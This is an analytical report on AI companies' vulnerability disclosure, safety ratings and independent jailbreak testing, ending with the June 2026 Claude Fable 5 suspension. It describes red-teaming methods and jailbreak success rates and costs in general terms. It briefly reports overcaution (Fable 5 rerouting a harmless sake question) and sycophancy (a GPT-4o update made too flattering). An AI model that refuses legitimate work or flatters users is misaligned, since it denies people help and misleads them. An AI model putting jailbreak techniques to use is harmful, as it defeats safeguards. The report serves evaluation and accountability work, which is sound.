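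They also compared timing, and found that companies added AI flaws to their policies only after academics had studied them and real incidents had occurred. The first company to mention AI was Tripadvisor, which excluded its AI product from its bounty in December 2018. By then the public record of AI incidents went back at least six years, and academics had been asking since 2006 whether machine learning could be secure. The delay was longest for model extraction. Researchers published the first such attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft became the first companies to accept reports of it in 2023.

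The delay was much shorter for flaws in language models. Piao and colleagues report that Asana, which makes work-management software, invited reports of prompt injection in 2020, about a year after related academic work. That date may be wrong, because they place Asana's change in March in one passage and in June in another, and public discussion of prompt injection grew rapidly only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

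Since then companies have changed their policies quickly. Seven made AI-related updates in 2023, at least 20 did in 2024, and more than 15 did in the first eight months of 2025. Policies started late and then grew faster than incidents or academic papers. About 70% of all the policy mentions date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers.

Companies whose policies came late may still have been dealing with AI flaws before then, either by accepting reports under general wording, as Cursor seems to have done, or by finding flaws through internal testing. Piao and colleagues could not see inside private bounty programmes, which ten of the companies ran, and they did not study red-teaming. They may also have missed some contact addresses, although a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have missed the same ones.

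The classifications look fairly dependable. Two team members independently classified 100 of the 422 passages about AI and agreed closely, scoring 0.816 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them then classified the rest.

In February 2024, a reviewer acting in a personal capacity tested whether companies answer reports of flaws. The reviewer looked for the reporting contacts of companies that had made safety commitments to the British and American governments, and sent them test reports. Most did so badly that a company could have reached the top five just by listing an email address and replying to messages, though Google and Nvidia got perfect scores. Companies generally handled ordinary security flaws better than flaws in models.

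The reviewer also looked for each company's press contact and found every one within minutes, so the companies were evidently able to make contact details easy to find when they wanted to. Although the test is more than two years old and many companies have rewritten their policies since, it checked something that can't be learned by reading a policy.

### Commitments to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and publishing reports on capabilities and safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

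They broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations or includes AI systems in its bug bounty. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. The approach drew on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measured how much developers disclosed about their models in October 2023 and again in May 2024.

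The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher.

The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. This commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned eight points between them, and the other 11 companies earned none.

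A zero here is weak evidence of poor security. A company may not disclose how it protects its weights because the details would help a thief, and some signatories mostly don't develop their own models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points but add that companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

High scores have a similar weakness. A developer gets the same point for reporting its adversarial tests whatever the results, and whether or not an outsider could reproduce them. Wang and colleagues also left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis, partly because they thought it fairer for companies to control their own scores. As a result, the study can't detect false claims. A company could also raise its score by publishing more without changing how it works.

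Part of the problem was that the commitments were often vaguely worded and the White House set up no system for checking whether companies complied. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report, within six months of making a promise, for example, what they have done. Such reports could also show whether a company had changed anything or was already doing what it promised.

### The AI Safety Index

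The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, before the US government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5. They used public documents, press reports, benchmark results and survey answers, and sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas.

Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. They judged against absolute standards rather than comparing companies, but each expert could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the six area grades.

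| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Current harms | Overall score (A+ = 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D | C- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | C- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D- | D | F | 0.65 | No |
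| DeepSeek | F | D- | D- | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | 0.33 | No |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to system cards. It covers a company's tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, independent review of the company's own evaluations, and bug bounties. OpenAI narrowly led this area, and two experts considered its coverage of risks the broadest. One expert found "gaping holes" in xAI's work, which included no data on whether its model could do AI research.

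No company did better at risk assessment than at information sharing, and all but Meta did worse. The information-sharing grade covers much besides test results, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that companies talk about safety better than they test for it. One of the grade's ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

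The grades for current harms are partly based on how models behave, including their scores on safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba failed on risk assessment but got C- for current harms, while Meta got D+ for risk assessment and D- for current harms. So a company with better-documented tests can have a worse grade for current harms. The current harms grade is only a loose measure of safeguards, because it also covers privacy, military work and past incidents. One expert marked Meta down over child safety, citing a jury finding of $375 million.

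The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts agreed or how each weighed the evidence. The difference between a C and a C+ therefore means little. The institute gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its table and C+ in its text. The gap between the top three and the bottom five is much larger, and a different weighting would be less likely to reverse it.

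### What the safety reports leave out

The experts found three omissions that almost every company shared. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index covered. In such a trial, researchers compare people with and without access to a model to measure how much it helps them carry out a harmful task. Without one, a developer can report that its model answers difficult biology questions but has less evidence of whether those answers would help a novice.

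Almost no company had an independent review of its safety evaluations. One expert noted that Anthropic had no independent audit, even though its safety framework commits to third-party audits. Companies used outside testers, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid theirs, and other companies disclosed little about how independent their testers were or what the testers were allowed to publish.

The third omission concerns how companies use models internally before release. Employees may use a powerful new model for some time before the public hears of it. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to this internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use by staff. The experts criticised the practice. OpenAI's rivals may do the same thing, but they avoided this specific criticism because, unlike OpenAI, they disclosed nothing about it.

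Companies can also revise the promises outsiders judge them by. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Document reviews are well suited to catching such changes because reviewers can compare the old and new versions.

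A company may have safety procedures that it doesn't publish. In its 2025 evidence on incident reporting, the Future of Life Institute listed "No information found" for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Yet OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans for AI safety incidents and could quickly withdraw a model worldwide. It had done so after an update made GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, too flattering. Z.ai said that it could withdraw a model within 12 hours and had a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies.

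These answers describe how a company would respond to an incident, which is different from a commitment to tell the public about one. They are also the companies' own accounts. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty telling a company that does little from one that discloses little.

Mistral, which ranked last, argued instead that the index does not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* (2026), an AFP story. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

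Mistral has a point about some of the indicators, because a developer can't monitor or repair downloaded copies of its model. But it can still test a model before releasing it, publish the results and explain how it decides what is too dangerous to release. Z.ai, which also releases open models, answered the survey.

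## Independent tests of safeguards compared with developers' own accounts

Someone outside the company has to attack a model to measure how hard it is to break, because published documents can't show this. The UK AI Security Institute has been doing this since late 2023 and has some of the best evidence on whether safeguards are improving. But it doesn't name the models it compares, so nobody can use the comparisons to check a particular system card. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave leads, named the models in a head-to-head test it published in July 2026.

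### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, but the effort required rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two tests on biological misuse. In the first, the tester applied a jailbreak that was already public. In the second, stronger safeguards meant the tester had to invent one, which the institute expects would take a novice far longer. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well. In general, the institute's universal jailbreaks draw out forbidden information almost as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards.

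Two models are too few to show a trend, and the institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. He called time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the testers' skill, and Davies said that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve, so a model that takes seven hours to break today may be better protected than one that took seven hours a year ago.

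More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. In a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, a security company, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them. Companies choose which of their models get the most advanced protections, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about the company's other models.

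### FAR.AI's head-to-head test

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies. They tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks earlier.

The team started with 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tried these combinations on harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

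Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three rounds. A candidate first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. The team ran the remaining candidates on the full set of 72 and counted one as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them. That threshold is stricter than the "majority of target queries" in Anthropic's second paper on classifiers, but looser than the test behind that paper's headline result, which required success on all eight queries. It also applies to one domain at a time, so a "universal" jailbreak here might work only for cyberattacks.

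The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's candidates did far better, with 385 of the 500 working on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had already exposed, but with more success. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the two methods' success rates ranked the weak spots in nearly the same order (correlation 0.93). A developer can therefore use a cheap automated search to find roughly where its model is weak, even though the search greatly understates how often a skilled attacker could succeed there.

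### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI's best-known figures are the average costs of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Each figure is the amount the team spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The averages imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagined an attacker who tries candidates one at a time, testing each on eight requests and dropping it unless at least half succeed. The attacker tests any candidate that passes on about 100 requests and stops at the first reliable one. The expected cost is the price of a query multiplied by the average number of queries per candidate and the number of candidates tried. The estimate rises if the working jailbreaks are close copies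 of one another, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten different ideas.

This method gives $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology, where the random search found nothing. It can also change which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, lists cyberattacks as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. By the second method, cyberattacks are the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, perhaps because many of the cyberattack jailbreaks were variations on the same idea. The models' ranking stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

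When a search found no jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues could not calculate an average cost per jailbreak, so they calculated a lower bound. If three in every 1,000 candidates worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). Having found none, they could be 95% confident that working candidates were rarer than that, and that an attacker would on average have to try more than 330 candidates to find one. They put the cost of trying that many at $14,200, though no amount of spending would produce a jailbreak if the pool contained no working candidates.

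The bound is the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. FAR.AI advertises a gap of more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models, but applying the second method throughout gives a bound of about 70 to 140 times the cost for Grok and 24 to 46 times the cost for Gemini. All these figures count only the fees for using the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, which would take time to build from scratch.

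### How much weight the results can bear

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. They consider these attacks more effective against well-defended models but too expensive to run on this scale. A result of zero therefore means that a model resisted a fixed set of common attacks. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the leaderboard, Gleave estimated that a determined expert could still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks. His estimate is consistent with the UK institute eventually breaking everything it tested.

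The Next Web reports that researchers at Cisco, a networking company, got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. This doesn't necessarily contradict FAR.AI's failure to find universal jailbreaks, since getting some information is much easier than getting detailed answers to three quarters of a long list of requests. But it suggests that a model can still give dangerous answers when testers have found no universal jailbreak.

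The grading was also imperfect. AI models graded the answers, and FAR.AI's own red-teamers checked a sample of 600. The AI graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In biology, they missed a third of the successes. If that rate applied evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The effect would be smaller if the graders missed mainly borderline answers, as they may have, but the zeros in biology are still weaker evidence than those in other domains.

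The human check gives some independent support to the good results for Anthropic and OpenAI. After a second review, the checkers judged that none of the 200 answers they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a successful jailbreak. But both models are older than those at the top of the leaderboard.

FAR.AI didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. In an earlier study that Gleave discussed on the podcast, jailbreaking a model trained to refuse mathematics questions cut its accuracy by up to 92%. More recent work by Anthropic researchers found almost no loss of accuracy in newer models. Some of the 448 jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini might be less dangerous if they produced wrong answers, but this seems unlikely to close the gap with the models that had none.

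The leaderboard also ranks models only on harmful requests, so a model that refused every question would tie for first place. Claude Fable 5 doesn't go that far, but it is very cautious. When Gleave asked it how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model. Part of its robustness comes from safeguards that also restrict legitimate users, and the leaderboard doesn't measure that effect.

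FAR.AI has tested models before release for many of the large developers, which gives it expertise that few other outsiders have. This earlier work may also affect the results, since a company that has already received FAR.AI's attacks could have trained its models against similar ones. FAR.AI showed the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards.

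Outside testers can exaggerate too. The launch post claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". According to Timm and colleagues, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain. Most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain, and none worked in biology. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes the 448 jailbreaks for Grok as "distinct", but the team adjusted its own cost estimate because many of them overlap.

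Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, told a journalist that the test was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that the company red-teams its models extensively and uses several layers of protection. Shah is right that a count of jailbreaks doesn't measure harm, but FAR.AI tested only for help with weapons and cyberattacks and required each jailbreak to work on most of the requests in a domain. Severity alone doesn't explain why the same attacks failed on Claude and GPT.

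### Whether the weak models could be fixed

Timm and colleagues also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists jailbreaks they think every leading model should withstand. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably get practical help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. The standard leaves out many kinds of attack, so a model that passes isn't necessarily secure, but one that fails lacks protections that other companies have already publicly described and deployed.

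One question raised earlier was whether developers keep quiet about flaws because they can't fix them. If Anthropic and OpenAI can block the attacks that work on Gemini and Grok, Google and xAI can't easily claim that those weaknesses can't be fixed. FAR.AI's launch post says that every weakness the organisation found already has a defence.

The repair could still be slow. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work, starting with Anthropic's classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI's layered defences in July 2025. Under the disclosure rule described earlier, developers have a strong reason not to admit a flaw that takes a year to fix, even if the fix is certain to work.

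Companies also disagree about which flaws are worth fixing. Gleave said on the podcast that when FAR.AI reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak, one developer replied that a fix was "not on our roadmap", while another gave the same kind of finding its highest priority. Two companies could therefore both write in their system cards that they had dealt with every high-priority report and mean quite different things.

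### Why an accurate system card can mislead

A developer can report its results truthfully and still leave readers with a false impression, because safeguards vary so much between subjects. Davies said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He said a model can look very robust in its system card, and people can still post harmful answers from it online soon after launch. The card may report its tests accurately, but most of those tests cover the best-defended subject, and the people posting online may have tried others.

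Before using any jailbreaks, FAR.AI sent each model technically detailed harmful requests and recorded how many the developer's systems blocked before the model began to answer.

| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 81% | 97% | 81% |
| Cyberattacks | 100% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Chemical | 100% | 3% | 3% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 20% | 0% | 3% |
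| Explosives | 100% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

All four companies blocked most of the biological requests at this stage, but Google and xAI blocked none of the requests about cyberattacks. If Google had published only its biology figure, it would have looked better protected than OpenAI.

Early blocking is only one layer of defence. The models themselves refused most of the requests that got through, at least until the team started using jailbreaks. Early blocking stopped few of the chemical requests sent to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in chemistry.

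Comparisons between versions of a model can mislead in the same way. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they produced about as many for Grok 4.5 or more, and the random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall. If xAI had announced that it had eliminated the known biological jailbreaks, the claim would have been true for this set of attacks, but customers might have concluded that Grok had become safer in general.

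Developers have reasons to start with biology. Gleave noted that their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that dangerous requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones there. Malicious code can resemble ordinary software, and programmers are among the companies' most valuable customers, so a wide safety margin for cyberattacks would lose them far more business than one for biology. The UK institute similarly suggests that misuse is easier to defend against when fewer legitimate requests resemble it.

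A product's settings can matter as much as the subject. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a Cisco test of 15 closed models from five companies. Attacks over several turns of conversation succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in its default setting. Turning on its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut the rate roughly in half. Cisco found no mention of such differences in any model card or public benchmark it reviewed.

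### Whether other tests agree

Cisco tested earlier models than FAR.AI did, but its results put the four companies in much the same order. Attacks over several turns succeeded 11% to 16% of the time against the Claude models, nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, 73% against Gemini 3 Pro and 88% against Grok 4.1 Fast. The agreement is useful because Cisco included the extended conversations that FAR.AI mostly left out.

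But Cisco also showed how much a ranking depends on the test. In single-message tests, GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate in the low single digits, and Gemini 3 Pro's was about 18%. For more than half of the models, the rate differed by at least 15 percentage points between single-message and long-conversation tests. Amazon's Nova models did better in long conversations, where Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of any model, about 8%. A developer that reports only single-message results may therefore overstate its model's protection or, less often, understate it.

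F5, a company that sells network and AI security products, publishes a security index on which higher scores are better. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) reported that scores for the latest flagship models ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. These highest and lowest scores are consistent with FAR.AI's results. However, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 only 65.35 when it joined the list, even though FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model. The two organisations run different tests, and a model can resist the most dangerous requests while complying with milder ones.

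The order can also change quickly. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists Grok 4.7 in third place with 93.31, slightly above Claude Opus 5. This suggests that July's results may be a poor guide to xAI's newer models. It doesn't prove that xAI has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found, because F5 sells security products and its index differs from FAR.AI's.

Google's models can perform best against other kinds of attack. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a newer set of tests by Gray Swan that includes prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The tests also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, another reason to be cautious about tests that use a fixed set of attacks.

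### Setting the results beside the developers' accounts

The test of order described earlier requires comparing what the developers reported. The best available comparison for these four companies is *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman's August 2025 review of their accounts of biological safeguards. The table shows his findings beside FAR.AI's results and the companies' 2026 risk-assessment grades from the Future of Life Institute.

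| Model tested in 2026 | What its developer had reported about biological safeguards by August 2025 | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert candidates | Developer's grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | A reasonable outline and decent evidence of robustness, the fullest of the four | 0 | 0 | C+ |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A reasonable outline and decent evidence of robustness | 0 | 0 | C+ |
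| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Almost nothing about the safeguards or how robust they were | 18 | 231 | C+ |
| Grok 4.5 | That it had deployed "filters", without saying what these were | 63 | 385 | D- |

Models from the two companies that had published evidence of strong safeguards resisted FAR.AI's attacks, while models from Google and xAI, which had published little, did not. In this rough comparison, the companies' disclosures matched the relative strength of their safeguards.

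The grades matched FAR.AI's test results less closely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, yet nearly half of the expert's candidate jailbreaks were universal for Gemini and none were for the other two companies' models. The graders were assessing how companies test for dangers and whether outsiders review the work, using evidence gathered before FAR.AI's test, so the mismatch doesn't mean they graded the companies wrongly. But a customer who treated the grade as a measure of protection would have missed a large difference between the models.

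The accounts that Stein-Perlman compared concern biology, where FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The large differences appeared in the other domains. A reader who inferred weak safeguards from Google's silence in 2025 might have been wrong about biology, at least by the time FAR.AI tested Gemini, but right about other domains. The accounts may be a better guide to how much a company invests in safeguards generally than to how well it protects any one subject.

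FAR.AI's test also can't show whether a developer's own figures are accurate, because FAR.AI used its own requests and attacks and didn't reproduce any company's published result. Many developers' claims are also relative. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol". FAR.AI found no jailbreaks for the older model, so the same test could show that the newer one is less robust but not that it is more robust. Checking OpenAI's claim would take a harder test that jailbreaks both models and compares the effort required.

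Four companies are too few to prove much. Someone guessing at random would pick the two with the stronger models one time in six, and the one that came last one time in four. Cisco's and F5's tests give more confidence that the differences between the models were real, but they mostly cover the same companies, so they add little evidence that disclosure and security go together.

OpenAI scored highest in the review of commitments to the White House, well above the average, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted Cisco's attacks in long conversations better than any of the OpenAI models in the test.

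## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, a month before FAR.AI tested the model and found no universal jailbreak. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic had just published a long system card for the model, so its statements during the dispute can be compared with its own testers' findings.

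### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers passed risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These classifiers were very important because Anthropic considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

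Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). But relations were already bad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a feud with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude and a disagreement about which foreign organisations had access to Mythos. It also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore not have been the government's only reason for acting.

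Soon after the launch, a hacker made the first public claim to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

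Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. The public has far less detail about those claims than about Amazon's.

Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei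 had refused.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m. According to CNAS, the US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

Talks in Washington stalled the following week. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, after nearly three weeks off the market.

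### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models concluded that breaking the company's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic made stronger claims in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order. It wrote that testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours and found them substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

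The card partly supports the claim of thousands of hours. The largest figure in its robustness section is about 1,000 hours of attacks in a public bounty, and those testers attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards added. Most of the specialist firms also tested a similar stand-in. Anthropic discloses this and says that the two sets of safeguards are not identical. It gives no hours for its own staff's work, so readers can't tell how much of the total was spent on Fable 5 itself.

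The claim that Fable 5 was better protected than earlier models has firmer support, at least in comparison with Anthropic's own earlier models. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. An unnamed outside partner also found Fable 5 more robust to harmful cybersecurity requests than any other model it had tested.

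Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass changed during the suspension. On 12 June, it said the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could find without a jailbreak. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. It named three less capable models that could find the same vulnerabilities, and said all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration.

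The later account is easier to check because it names the models, but it leaves unclear why Anthropic classified the bypass as a minor jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks only work blocked out of caution. In a post explaining what Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop, Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The demonstration may have been too simple to count as high-risk, since even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce it.

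### The UK institute's jailbreak

CNAS says the system card reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it within days. The card's wording is compatible with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, although the two seem to conflict.

The card quotes the institute's findings. Within a few hours, the institute's team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking "in domains like vulnerability discovery and exploitation". After about two more days, the team had jailbreaks for longer tasks, in which the model uses software tools over a series of steps. These "sometimes enabled multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls", but the team could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. CNAS's one-sentence summary omits the "sometimes" and the lack of reliability on long tasks.

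The difference is mainly in scope. Anthropic defines universal jailbreaks in the card as ones that unblock "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". Its test tasks include developing ransomware and breaking into a target system, which take more than an answer to one question. A jailbreak that works well only on single questions would not meet that definition.

Three days later, in its statement of 12 June, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak more loosely, as one "unblocking a wide range of cyber capabilities". Elsewhere, the UK institute has required only that a universal jailbreak work across a range of malicious requests. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer questions in several areas of hacking might meet either definition. In the card, the institute doesn't say whether it considers its jailbreak universal.

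Anthropic published the institute's findings before it made its statement, so timing doesn't explain the difference. The findings were interim, however, as the institute was still testing when the model came out and was modifying its attack in ways that might make it work on long tasks. Anthropic corrected other parts of the card on 11 and 25 June but listed no change to this passage. On 30 June it repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

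Anthropic also wrote in its 12 June statement that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either entirely benign responses or minor findings with "no Mythos-specific uplift". If this claim covers testing before launch, it is harder to reconcile with the card, given the malicious actions the UK institute reported. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, had also got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite Fable 5's safeguards, after spending five days adapting an earlier attack. Anthropic may have meant only reports received since the launch. It could also argue that neither result demonstrated abilities unique to Mythos.

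Anthropic wrote in the card that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The UK institute defeated them within a few hours on single questions, but had not fully defeated them on long tasks by the time of the interim report. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing was rushed and its methods were new.

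### Why the government was not persuaded

Anthropic told officials that other models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. Officials were more concerned about what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they fell short of the level set by Mythos. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can find the same vulnerabilities, because a jailbreak that produces something harmless could still be a warning that the next one will produce something worse.

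Anthropic argues that a minor jailbreak is poor evidence of a more serious one, because Fable 5's wide safety margin means an attacker can get past the outermost blocks and still be stopped before reaching anything dangerous. Whether this is right depends on how much harder it is to get past the remaining blocks. The UK institute's jailbreak gives some reason to worry, because it reached some malicious actions. That result was probably better evidence for the government's concern than Amazon's report, and it had been in the system card since 9 June.

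Outside security specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and concluded that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed, and any attempt would only weaken the model for defense" (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed a letter calling for the controls to be lifted. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good.

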